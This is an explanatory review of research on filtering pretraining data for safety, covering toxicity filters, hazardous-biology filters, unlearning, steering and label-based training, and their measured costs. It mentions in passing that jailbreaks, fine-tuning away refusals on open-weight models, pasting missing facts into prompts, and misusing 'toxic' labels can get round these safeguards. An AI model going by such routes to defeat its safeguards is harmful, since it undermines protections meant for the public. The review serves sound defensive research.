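# Filtering pretraining data for safety: its costs and how filtered knowledge returns

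## What pretraining filters do and how they are judged

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted text from the data a language model is first trained on. Developers have long used it to make models less likely to produce insults and obscenity. More recently, they have used it to remove text containing technical knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, hoping that a model that has never read about a subject will be of little use to someone who wants to misuse that knowledge.

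### Where the filter acts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers by training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides into stages. The first is curation, in which the developer gathers text from across the internet, removes duplicates and puts the rest into a standard form. Next comes pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage. The model predicts the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After weeks or months, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of science, but it still only continues text.

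Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answers that people or automatic checks prefer. This stage also includes refusal training, in which the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with polite refusals until it declines such requests by itself. This changes how the model responds, but the knowledge from pretraining stays in the weights. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), makes the same distinction between filtering, which limits what a model acquires, and safety fine-tuning, which teaches an already capable model to reject harm.

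A pretraining filter removes material from the training data before the model learns from it. Filters on a finished chatbot instead block suspicious prompts or answers, without changing the model itself. Developers can combine pretraining filters with other safeguards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus, then put the model through separate safety post-training.

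### Two different targets

Toxicity is a matter of how a text is written. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual definition, "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" that tends to drive people out of a discussion. People can write about almost any subject in a toxic tone, and most of the words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones.

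Hazardous knowledge consists of facts about a subject, whatever the tone of the text. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort biology knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is what any student learns about cells, the middle is expert knowledge such as reverse genetics (laboratory methods for reconstructing a virus), and the highest is instructions for making a weapon. They want to remove the middle level and leave the lowest alone, reasoning that a model without the middle level cannot supply the highest either.

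A filter may not affect a model's knowledge and its propensities in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts toxicity as a propensity, which a model can display without knowing anything precise. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a filter that finds that part could in principle keep them out altogether. It is much less obvious what a filter would have to delete to make a model incapable of being toxic.

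### From word lists to written rules

A modern corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents or more, so which filters a developer can use depends largely on the cost of checking each document.

String matching takes the least compute of the filtering methods. Most pretraining still relies on simple rules of this kind, which drop pages from certain web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). To filter a scientific subject, developers use a blocklist of technical terms instead. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract such terms from some 24,000 documents on risky biology, then flagged every document in their corpus that contained two or more. But a blocklist ignores context. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that "virus" may refer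 to a topic in virology or in computer security.

A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a document is to be unwanted. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several for the AI company Anthropic. One of them, fastText, bases its score only on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur, and only string matching took less compute. A small language model fine-tuned on labelled documents takes orders of magnitude more compute to run, but its score can reflect how a passage uses its words. Both kinds need labelled examples, which can be hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues assembled almost 200,000 documents for theirs, labelled partly by experts and partly by a language model. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a large model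 write harmful and harmless examples.

The most compute-intensive option is to have a large language model check each document against a set of written rules, which Chen and colleagues call a constitution. A developer can revise these rules in an afternoon without training a new classifier, but Chen and colleagues judged that running a large model over an entire corpus would take too much compute. Developers commonly reduce the compute needed by running filters in series. In the two-stage pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, a blocklist passes the great majority of documents using almost no compute, and a classifier then checks only the documents the blocklist flags.

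Most of these systems use document filtering, which keeps or deletes a whole document. Rathi and Radford study token filtering, which targets only the unwanted words and keeps the rest of the document. In one version, the model still sees the unwanted words but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them, so the model never sees them.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier gives each document a score, and the filter removes documents that score above a threshold its developers choose. Two metrics describe the effects of this choice.

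Suppose that a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 50 unwanted ones. With a high threshold the filter removes 60 documents, and 40 of them are unwanted. Recall is the share of all unwanted documents that the filter catches: 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really are unwanted: 40 out of 60, or 67%. So 10 unwanted documents stay in the corpus and 20 harmless ones are lost. Now the developer lowers the threshold, and the filter removes 150 documents, 48 of them unwanted. Recall climbs to 96% while precision drops to 32%. Only two unwanted documents remain, but 102 harmless ones have gone with the others. (Real corpora often contain a far smaller proportion of unwanted text than one document in 20, which pushes precision lower still.)

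Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, it is 0.73 at the high threshold and 0.48 at the low one. Rathi and Radford normally set their threshold where F1 is highest on a held-out sample of text. This is a sensible default for comparing methods, but it is not obviously the right choice for a developer, because F1 doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer who fears a leak of weapons knowledge much more than the loss of some ordinary biology could reasonably prefer the low threshold despite its lower F1. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err toward removing too much.

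### The case for filtering, and the doubts

Developers have to decide what to filter before an expensive training run, and changing that decision may require another run. Refusal training is far more convenient, but it leaves the knowledge in the model, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around the refusals. The problem is worse for an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters, train away the refusals and run it where no developer is watching. Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer can never recall the copies.

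One response is unlearning, a group of methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it in pretraining. These methods typically use two collections of text, one containing what the model should forget and one used to preserve what it should keep.

Pretraining filters are usually compared with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced. RMU trains the model further so that its internal activity on text about the unwanted subject moves towards a random pattern, while its activity on other text stays nearly unchanged.

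*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) presents circuit breaking, which interrupts a model when it begins to produce something harmful. Training pushes the internal state that leads to the harmful output in an unrelated direction, so that the model cannot finish the answer. Harmless examples are again used in training to preserve the rest of the model's behavior.

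Knowledge suppressed in this way tends to return after a little further training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that post-training rarely changes how a model stores what it knows. This is an argument for filtering, since it may be better never to teach a model knowledge that is so hard to remove. EleutherAI, the research group that led the paper, gives an example in *Deep Ignorance*, its plain-language companion to the paper. A model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses.

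The argument for filtering is attractive, but it overlooks that a model may need some knowledge of harmful material to recognise it, and so to refuse or warn. Filtering the corpus could therefore produce a model that knows less about harm and also handles it worse. Rathi and Radford test this possibility.

The effect of filtering may not last. Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that users might put filtered knowledge back by fine-tuning. Users can also paste the missing facts into the prompt or give the model a search engine. Whether this defeats the purpose of filtering depends on how much text, skill and money it takes, and on whether someone who has collected that text still needs the model.

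Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, argue that the corpora are so large that developers have to use imperfect filters that take little compute, and that these must either let some dangerous text through or delete useful text. Unwanted passages often appear inside otherwise harmless documents, and much of the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might matter more as models grow. Bengio and colleagues add that web text comes in many languages and that the harm in a passage can depend on its context.

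### Comparing two models

Researchers test a filter by training two models from scratch that differ only in whether the filter was applied to their data. This is the only design that directly shows what a model would have learned from the deleted text. EleutherAI says that because its own models share the same architecture and training settings, any difference between them can be attributed to the data.

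Deleting text makes a corpus smaller, and a model trained on less text may be worse for that reason alone. Chen and colleagues therefore drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. In both cases, new or repeated text takes the place of what was removed, so the experiment measures the effect of exchanging one portion of text for another.

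Researchers then test both models on the forget domain, which is the subject the filter is meant to keep out, and the retain domain, which is everything the model should still learn. A good filter leaves the model much worse on the forget domain and no worse on the retain domain. The most informative retain tests cover subjects close to the forget domain. A filter against weapons biology is unlikely to harm a model's knowledge of poetry, so O'Brien and colleagues also test school and college biology, and Chen and colleagues test ordinary chemistry and biology.

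To test the forget domain, many researchers use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Specialists wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions, which cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, because a public test of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. According to Li and colleagues, a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows.

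Guessing alone gives 25% on such a test, so Chen and colleagues measure accuracy from that floor:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

If the unfiltered model scored 45% and the filtered one 35%, the relative score would be 0.5, meaning that filtering had removed half of the measurable knowledge. Models can also use clues in the options' wording, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measure the probability a model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

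Some experiments use a proxy domain, a harmless subject that stands in for a dangerous one. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Besides testing the models on exam questions, they measured loss, which is lower the better a model predicts a given text, on medical articles and on articles from other fields. Measuring loss works even for models too small to pass an exam. However, the experiment cannot show whether a filter that separates medicine from biology would do as well at separating dangerous virology from useful virology.

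Researchers can also use the same pair of models to test attacks. They fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject and measure how long it takes to match the unfiltered model, whose performance represents full recovery.

Testing filters is expensive because each version of a filter needs its own pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues used models with 6.9 billion parameters, and Rathi and Radford used models with at most 1.8 billion, far fewer than leading commercial systems have. Companies could run larger experiments, but EleutherAI observes that competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits give them reasons to keep quiet about their training data.

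## Toxicity filtering: models trained with and without toxic text

Experiments on toxic text are older than those on hazardous knowledge. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found that a model trained on less toxic text writes less of it, but may become worse at telling toxic text from harmless text. In 2025, other researchers deliberately added toxic text to the training data, arguing that a model with a clear internal representation of toxicity is easier to stop from producing toxic text.

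### Filtering and toxic output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind ran one of the early experiments, reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages, with Perspective, a commercial classifier trained on online comments labelled for toxicity. Its score estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. They trained one model with 1.4 billion parameters on all of C4, and three more of the same size without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These cutoffs left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

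The researchers tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 openings from web text. Each model wrote 25 short continuations of every opening, and the researchers counted the openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With harmless openings, this happened 44% of the time for the unfiltered model, 28% under the mildest filter and 17% under the strictest. With toxic openings, the figures were 87%, 63% and 41%. The strictest filter reduced toxic output but didn't eliminate it, even though it kept only the cleanest fifth of C4 and just 0.6% of the original documents had scored 0.5 or higher.

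Checking the output worked better. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four candidates for each continuation with the unfiltered model and used a second classifier to pick an acceptable one. This cut the rates to 5% for harmless openings and 31% for toxic ones, with no new pretraining. Adding the strictest data filter lowered them to 1% and 8%.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the results, so these figures may overstate what the data filters achieved. To check, they had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three ratings per text. On average, the human ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the models had become less toxic. But after strong detoxification, people often disagreed with Perspective's remaining high scores. A lower score may then only mean that the model has stopped writing harmless sentences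 that Perspective scores as toxic, and a developer who keeps pushing the score down will overestimate the improvement.

Such errors arise partly because Perspective was trained on forum comments, which differ from a language model's output. Cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can also leave half a word that looks like an insult. Human raters are an imperfect standard too. Their agreement on the unfiltered model's text was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Detoxification also made the models worse at predicting text, especially text by and about minorities.

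### Filtering and recognition

Developers want language models to avoid producing toxic text, but also to recognise it, since online platforms use them to moderate comments. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured both abilities in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a study in which they pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They filtered C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, scientific papers and computer code, using five Perspective thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents, and a list of banned words.

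After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled examples and tested how well it identified toxicity on four datasets. To measure toxic generation, they used RealToxicityPrompts and prompts designed to elicit biased remarks about gender, race and religion, and again scored the outputs with Perspective. They measured general ability with a broad collection of question-answering tests. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on the full corpus.

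| Documents removed | Share of C4 removed | C4: toxicity identification | C4: toxic generation | C4: question answering | Share of the Pile removed | Pile: toxicity identification | Pile: toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 2.3% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.9% | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Score above 0.9 | 5.1% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 | 2.6% | −0.9 | −9.2 |
| Score above 0.7 | 14.2% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 | 9.2% | −1.0 | −18.1 |
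| Score above 0.5 | 24.2% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 | 19.3% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| Score above 0.3 | 39.2% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 | 39.9% | −2.7 | −31.1 |
| Any banned word | 21.4% | −1.8 | −25.6 | – | 29.3% | −1.6 | −28.0 |
| Score below 0.06 (inverse) | 7.8% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 | – | – | – |

Stricter filters reduced toxic generation a lot and toxicity identification a little, except for the strictest filter on C4, which reduced identification by 5.2%. Nearly all of that drop came from DynaHate, a dataset of adversarial examples, where the fourth-round score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On Toxigen, another test of hate speech, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The heavily filtered model still handled most of the cases that are easy for an unfiltered model but did worse on the harder ones.

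The smaller losses may be due to chance, because the researchers could afford only one pretraining run for each version of the data. They reported the unfiltered C4 model twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside a set of quality filters, and the two sets of identification scores differ by as much as 1.9 points. Most of the losses in the table are no larger than that. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though, because on both corpora every stricter threshold lowered the average further.

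It is less clear whether the missing toxicity caused the losses. The filtered corpora were smaller, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might explain the poorer question answering. Their inverse filter is evidence against that explanation, because it also shrank C4, by 7.8%, yet the model improved at both toxicity identification and question answering. But toxic and harmless documents also differ in length and quality. The highly toxic documents in C4 were about two and a half times as long as average, and their text quality was higher than that of low-toxicity documents. In the Pile, the books were the most profane part and also among the best written. A toxicity filter therefore removes a lot of long, competent prose, while an inverse filter probably removes shorter and poorer pages.

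The quality filters provide a useful comparison. They use a classifier that prefers text resembling Wikipedia and books, and the strictest one discarded more than half of C4. Identification nevertheless improved by 1.8%, and toxic generation rose by 9.6%. (The caption above the detailed results states that quality filtering *decreases* toxicity identification. This appears to be a mistake, because the scores below it and the main text both show an increase.)

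Longpre and colleagues concluded that during pretraining, developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity, since other methods can curb toxic output later. On this view, a model has to see toxic text to learn to recognise it, so deleting that text helps with toxic output, the easier problem, but makes recognition, the harder one, worse.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

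If toxic text is useful to learn from, a developer could keep it and mark it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) called this conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored each sentence or line of the corpus and put a "good" marker before those that passed a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learns what kind of text follows each marker. In use, the developer places the "good" marker before the prompt and stops the model from writing either marker. When the researchers instead added markers to a model that had already finished pretraining, both its behaviour and its capabilities got noticeably worse during the first 100 million tokens of that training.

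In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested two ways of labelling text for toxicity. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, about 4% of which scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. One method, MEDA, put a short score such as "toxicity: 0.5" before a sample. The other, INST, used an ordinary sentence such as "This is a toxic post." In INST, they left around two thirds of the samples unlabelled so that the model would also learn to handle text without labels. For comparison, they trained a filtered model on the same amount of data, replacing the toxic samples with harmless ones.

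INST, with a non-toxic label before each prompt, cut the probability of toxic output by an average of 61% across models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 17% for the filter. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were about 70% and 20%. Scores on five standard language tests hardly changed.

Prabhumoye and colleagues expected the filter to damage the model's ability to detect insults and bias, but the filtered models did 2.5% better than the unfiltered ones, and INST models did 1.3% better. At the largest size, the gains were 11.5% and 12.7%, respectively. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on harmless text assigns a low probability to toxic sentences, which may help it distinguish them from harmless ones.

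Prabhumoye and colleagues also trained a small model after deleting whole toxic documents without replacing them, and its bias detection fell by 8%. The contrast is weak evidence that losing data matters more than losing toxicity, since the filter removed only 2.5% of the documents and the comparison used a single pair of 357-million-parameter models. The tests also differed from those of Longpre and colleagues, whose models first trained on thousands of labelled examples. Prabhumoye's models classified text after seeing 32 examples in the prompt, and a model may do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

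A more basic weakness of labelling is that the model still learns to write the toxic text. The non-toxic label in the prompt accounted for about 54 percentage points of INST's 61% reduction, so without it the INST models were only about 7% less likely than unfiltered ones to produce toxic text, a smaller improvement than the filter gave. Prabhumoye and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone can use the toxic label to request toxic text. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, consider this especially serious for open-weight models, whose users control the prompt completely and can figure out how the labels work.

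A more recent, related method labels text by its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a model writes less toxic text when the prompt begins with Wikipedia's address. The effect also appeared in a model with standard pretraining, so part of it seems to come from associations with Wikipedia that models learn without source labels. This experiment used a different toxicity classifier, Detoxify, so such effects do not depend entirely on Perspective.

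### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the WMDP benchmark) took the case for training on toxic text further. They argued that developers should judge a corpus by the model that results after post-training, because hardly anyone uses a model straight after pretraining. They predicted that adding toxic text would make the pretrained model more toxic but the post-trained model less toxic.

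Their explanation starts from how a model stores concepts. A model turns each piece of text it reads into a list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research suggests that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so the further a point lies along the "toxicity" direction, the more toxic the text. But a model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

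If toxic text is rare in the corpus, the model gains little by giving toxicity its own direction and may store it in nearly the same direction as an unrelated concept. A developer who later pushes the activations away from toxicity will also push them away from the other concept, which harms the model's general ability. With more toxic examples in pretraining, the toxicity direction becomes more distinct, and the developer can push harder before doing the same damage.

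Li and colleagues first tested this on a toy model. They defined the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the concept's direction, written as a vector of length one. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. When N concepts share M dimensions, the most entangled concept cannot score below

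√[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)]

The toy model had only four dimensions to represent 12 concepts, which were short sequences from three artificial sources. The minimum possible entanglement was therefore 0.43, but typical entanglement was around 0.8. The researchers started with one source rare and gradually increased its share, training the model ten times on each mixture. That source's sequences were more entangled than the others at first and approached the average as their share grew.

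The researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They held the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice. Every model saw the same clean text, which avoids the problem that filtering shrinks the corpus.

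To see whether toxicity had become easier to locate inside the model, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations and try to separate toxic statements from harmless ones with a flat boundary. They fitted a probe to each of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Average probe accuracy was between 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text. That shift is small, but the number of heads with especially high accuracy also grew, and a developer would use those heads for steering. The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. About 11 were toxic in the model trained on 4chan text, compared with 6 in the other.

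These results support only part of the proposed mechanism. Li and colleagues measured overlap between concepts only in the toy model. In Olmo-1B, they measured how well toxic text separates from harmless text, but a concept can be easy to separate even when its direction overlaps with those of other concepts.

The researchers next tested inference-time intervention, also called steering, which shifts the activations of selected heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. They steered 30 heads at three strengths and used Perspective to score the output for toxicity, from 0 to 100, on 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets. To check whether steering harmed the model's general performance, they measured its loss on ordinary web text.

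| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
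| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan data was, as expected, more toxic than the clean model before steering, but it was less toxic after steering of equal strength. Because the same strength of steering raises one model's loss more than the other's, it is fairer to compare them at equal loss. On Toxigen, the 4chan model's advantage remains large: it scores 8 at a loss of about 2.85, while the clean model scores 20 at a slightly higher loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage almost disappears, with scores of 14 and 13. It is clearer with weak steering, where the 4chan model reaches a toxicity of 20 at a loss of 2.65 and the clean model reaches it at 2.72. Li and colleagues also used Toxigen text to train their probes, which may partly explain why the results are much stronger on that dataset.

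Strong steering makes both models worse at predicting text. A loss of 2.60 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones, and a loss of 3.23 corresponds to 25 tokens. Some of the very low toxicity in the last row could come from text that no longer makes much sense. Li and colleagues measured toxicity only with Perspective, whose scores can't show whether this happened. Welbl and colleagues had already shown that these scores become less reliable for heavily detoxified models.

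The benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text. Above that, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues do not present 10% as a general rule and advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment. The added text itself barely reduced general ability. The average over eight standard tests stayed at 51% or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, even when the models had trained on equal numbers of tokens. However, guessing gives 25%, so MMLU is not very informative for models this weak.

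Steering is mainly a research technique, and most developers use fine-tuning instead, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with two common post-training methods. With supervised fine-tuning, adding 10% 4chan data to pretraining lowered toxicity on Toxigen only slightly, from 39.3 to 37.6. With direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity fell much further, from 38.9 to 27.5 on Toxigen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is arguably their most practical result, because the method requires no access to the model's activations during use. But commercial assistants go through several such stages as well as refusal training, which together might remove the difference between models pretrained with and without toxic text.

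Li and colleagues also compared their approach with the labelling method INST, which reduced toxicity on Toxigen from 41.4 to 19.0 but on RealToxicityPrompts only from 31.2 to 30.1. Prabhumoye and colleagues had found a much larger reduction on RealToxicityPrompts. The two groups used different models, corpora and summary measures, so this is not strictly a failed replication, but it suggests that labelling is less dependable than the original figures imply.

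### Is it the toxicity that helps?

The model in the 4chan experiment may have benefited from seeing how people talk online, and not from the abuse. Forum text is informal, argumentative and full of slang, and C4 contains less of that. Li and colleagues did not test this possibility by training a model on harmless forum posts.

Wang and colleagues ran such a control in a separate experiment on a similar model, OLMo 1B, which had been pretrained on a corpus already filtered for toxicity. They repeated the last four billion tokens of pretraining, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed that filter. One version of the model was trained on the whole documents and another on only their harmless sentences. They ran each version three times and trained probes to separate toxic from harmless online comments.

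The full documents improved recognition, but the harmless Reddit sentences did not. This is good evidence that the model learns something from toxicity itself, and it comes from a different forum and different test data than the work of Li and colleagues. The control is imperfect because the harmless sentences totaled 97 million tokens and the full documents 212 million. In a further test with a single run per setting, recognition kept improving as the researchers raised the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a billion. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, improved recognition in every model.

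Training on the full documents also made the model write more toxic text, as in the earlier studies. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this with a masked version, in which the model sees the toxic words but isn't trained to predict them, as in one form of token filtering. The model still has to predict the harmless words that follow, and to do that well it needs to make some sense of the toxic words.

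A second version actively lowers the probability of the most toxic words. Both versions recognised toxicity better than the model trained normally on the documents, and both wrote less of it. The second was slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because the penalty spread to the forum's general style. If these results hold when a model trains this way from the start, which Wang and colleagues could not afford to test, a developer would not have to choose between a model that recognises toxic text and one that avoids writing it.

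Evidence from a longer pretraining run is more mixed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as in the 4chan experiment. One model was trained only on safe text. Others were also trained on harmful material that a language model had rewritten with warnings, turned into examples of refusal or, in some versions, marked with a special tag, techniques taken from earlier work by Maini and colleagues. The model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue harmful requests. Probes separated harmful from safe text better in models trained on the treated material from the beginning, especially when it was tagged.

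Both findings are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, but neither isolates the effect of exposure to harmful text. The safe-only model also missed the warnings and examples of refusal, and without tags, separation improved only slightly. The timing of exposure is a further difficulty for the proposed mechanism. The models with the clearest separation saw the treated material from the first token, but under ordinary sampling, the safest models first saw it only after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Early exposure gave the best results only with a decoding method that uses the tags to discard unsafe continuations as the model writes. A distinct internal representation of harm therefore seems to help mainly when a developer has a tool that acts on it, such as steering.

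## Hazard filtering: what the models lose and what it costs them

Filters for hazardous knowledge have given clearer results than filters for toxicity. In the main experiments, filtering measurably reduced the model's knowledge of the unwanted subject and did little harm to its other abilities. The size of the reduction is harder to determine, because the same filter seems to remove about half of a model's hazardous knowledge when measured with one version of a test and nearly all of it when measured with another.

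### A 33% reduction

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on a full pretraining corpus and one on the same corpus with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. They describe the models only as medium-sized. On hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark, the unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered one 30.8% (both ±0.4 points). Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 points.

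The larger figure is measured from the 25% that guessing would give. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above 25% and the filtered model 5.8, a third less.

Suppose that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. On 1,000 questions, an unfiltered model that knows 116 answers will guess the other 884 and get 221 of them right, for a total of 337. A filtered model that knows 77 answers will get about 308 right. Under this assumption, filtering removed 39 answers, which is a third of what the model knew but only 4% of the test. The relative loss sounds more impressive because the unfiltered model knew so few of the answers.

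The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the difference between the models is about five times its standard error. The percentage reduction is less certain, and its true value could easily be 28% or 39%. It is also hard to know how the same filter would affect a model that answered most of the questions correctly.

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison at several thresholds. Stricter thresholds removed more hazardous knowledge but eventually harmed other abilities, especially ordinary chemistry and biology. The 33% figure comes from a threshold of 0.939, at which they found no significant drop on any of their harmless tests, which covered natural science, mathematics, general knowledge, prose and code. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can make a method look slightly better than it is, although four of the five harmless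 abilities showed no clear damage at other thresholds either.

The exception was mathematics, where the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one at some thresholds and better at others. This is most likely noise, since there is no obvious reason why removing text about weapons should improve a model's mathematics. But a test this noisy could also miss a small real loss.

Chen and colleagues tried adding a second check by a much larger model, which had been the most accurate classifier on their synthetic test documents. Disappointingly, the combined filter slightly increased the score on hazardous questions.

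### Two filters for risky biology

*Deep Ignorance* describes its models in much more detail. O'Brien and colleagues trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model in two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second, called annealing, used 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Half of this text came from the web, about 30% came from academic and encyclopedic sources, and the rest was instructions, questions and answers. The researchers included more science than usual in this mixture so that the unfiltered model would know enough about risky biology for a filter to make a difference. They trained only until that model scored about 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test.

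The strong filter deleted every document that a blocklist of 6,178 terms flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter differed only in the second stage, the last 50 billion tokens, where it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and deleted only those the classifier also judged risky, about 5%. The researchers replaced the deleted documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant.

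The researchers trained two more models that used the classifier in the first stage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two versions of WMDP-Bio and on tests of general ability. The general average covers MMLU, PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing plausible continuations).

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | WMDP-Bio average | MMLU | General average |
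|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 39.66 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Strong: blocklist alone in both stages | 35.37 | 24.44 | 29.90 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Weak: classifier added in annealing | 33.99 | 26.77 | 30.38 | 44.82 | 57.88 |
| Classifier added in both stages | 35.25 | 25.74 | 30.50 | 43.91 | 57.37 |
| Classifier added in the first stage only | 36.75 | 25.19 | 30.97 | 43.16 | 56.22 |

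All four filters lowered the WMDP-Bio average by nine or ten points, about three times the drop that Chen and colleagues found. The unfiltered model also started higher, so its score had further to fall. The strong filter removed 42% of the model's advantage over random guessing on the multiple-choice version and all of it on the cloze version. The weak filter removed 50% and 84%, respectively.

The table is less useful for ranking the filters. Most of the gaps between filters are smaller than two points. The multiple-choice version has 868 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points from the sample of questions alone. Each row also comes from a single training run.

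Filtering barely changed general ability. The two models whose annealing data was filtered with only a blocklist had the lowest MMLU scores, about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model, so the cruder filter probably did reduce ability somewhat. The weak filter's higher general average is not good evidence that filtering helps, because almost all of the gain comes from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. A separate comparison in the paper puts the unfiltered model at 52% on that test, so the 47% baseline is not very stable.

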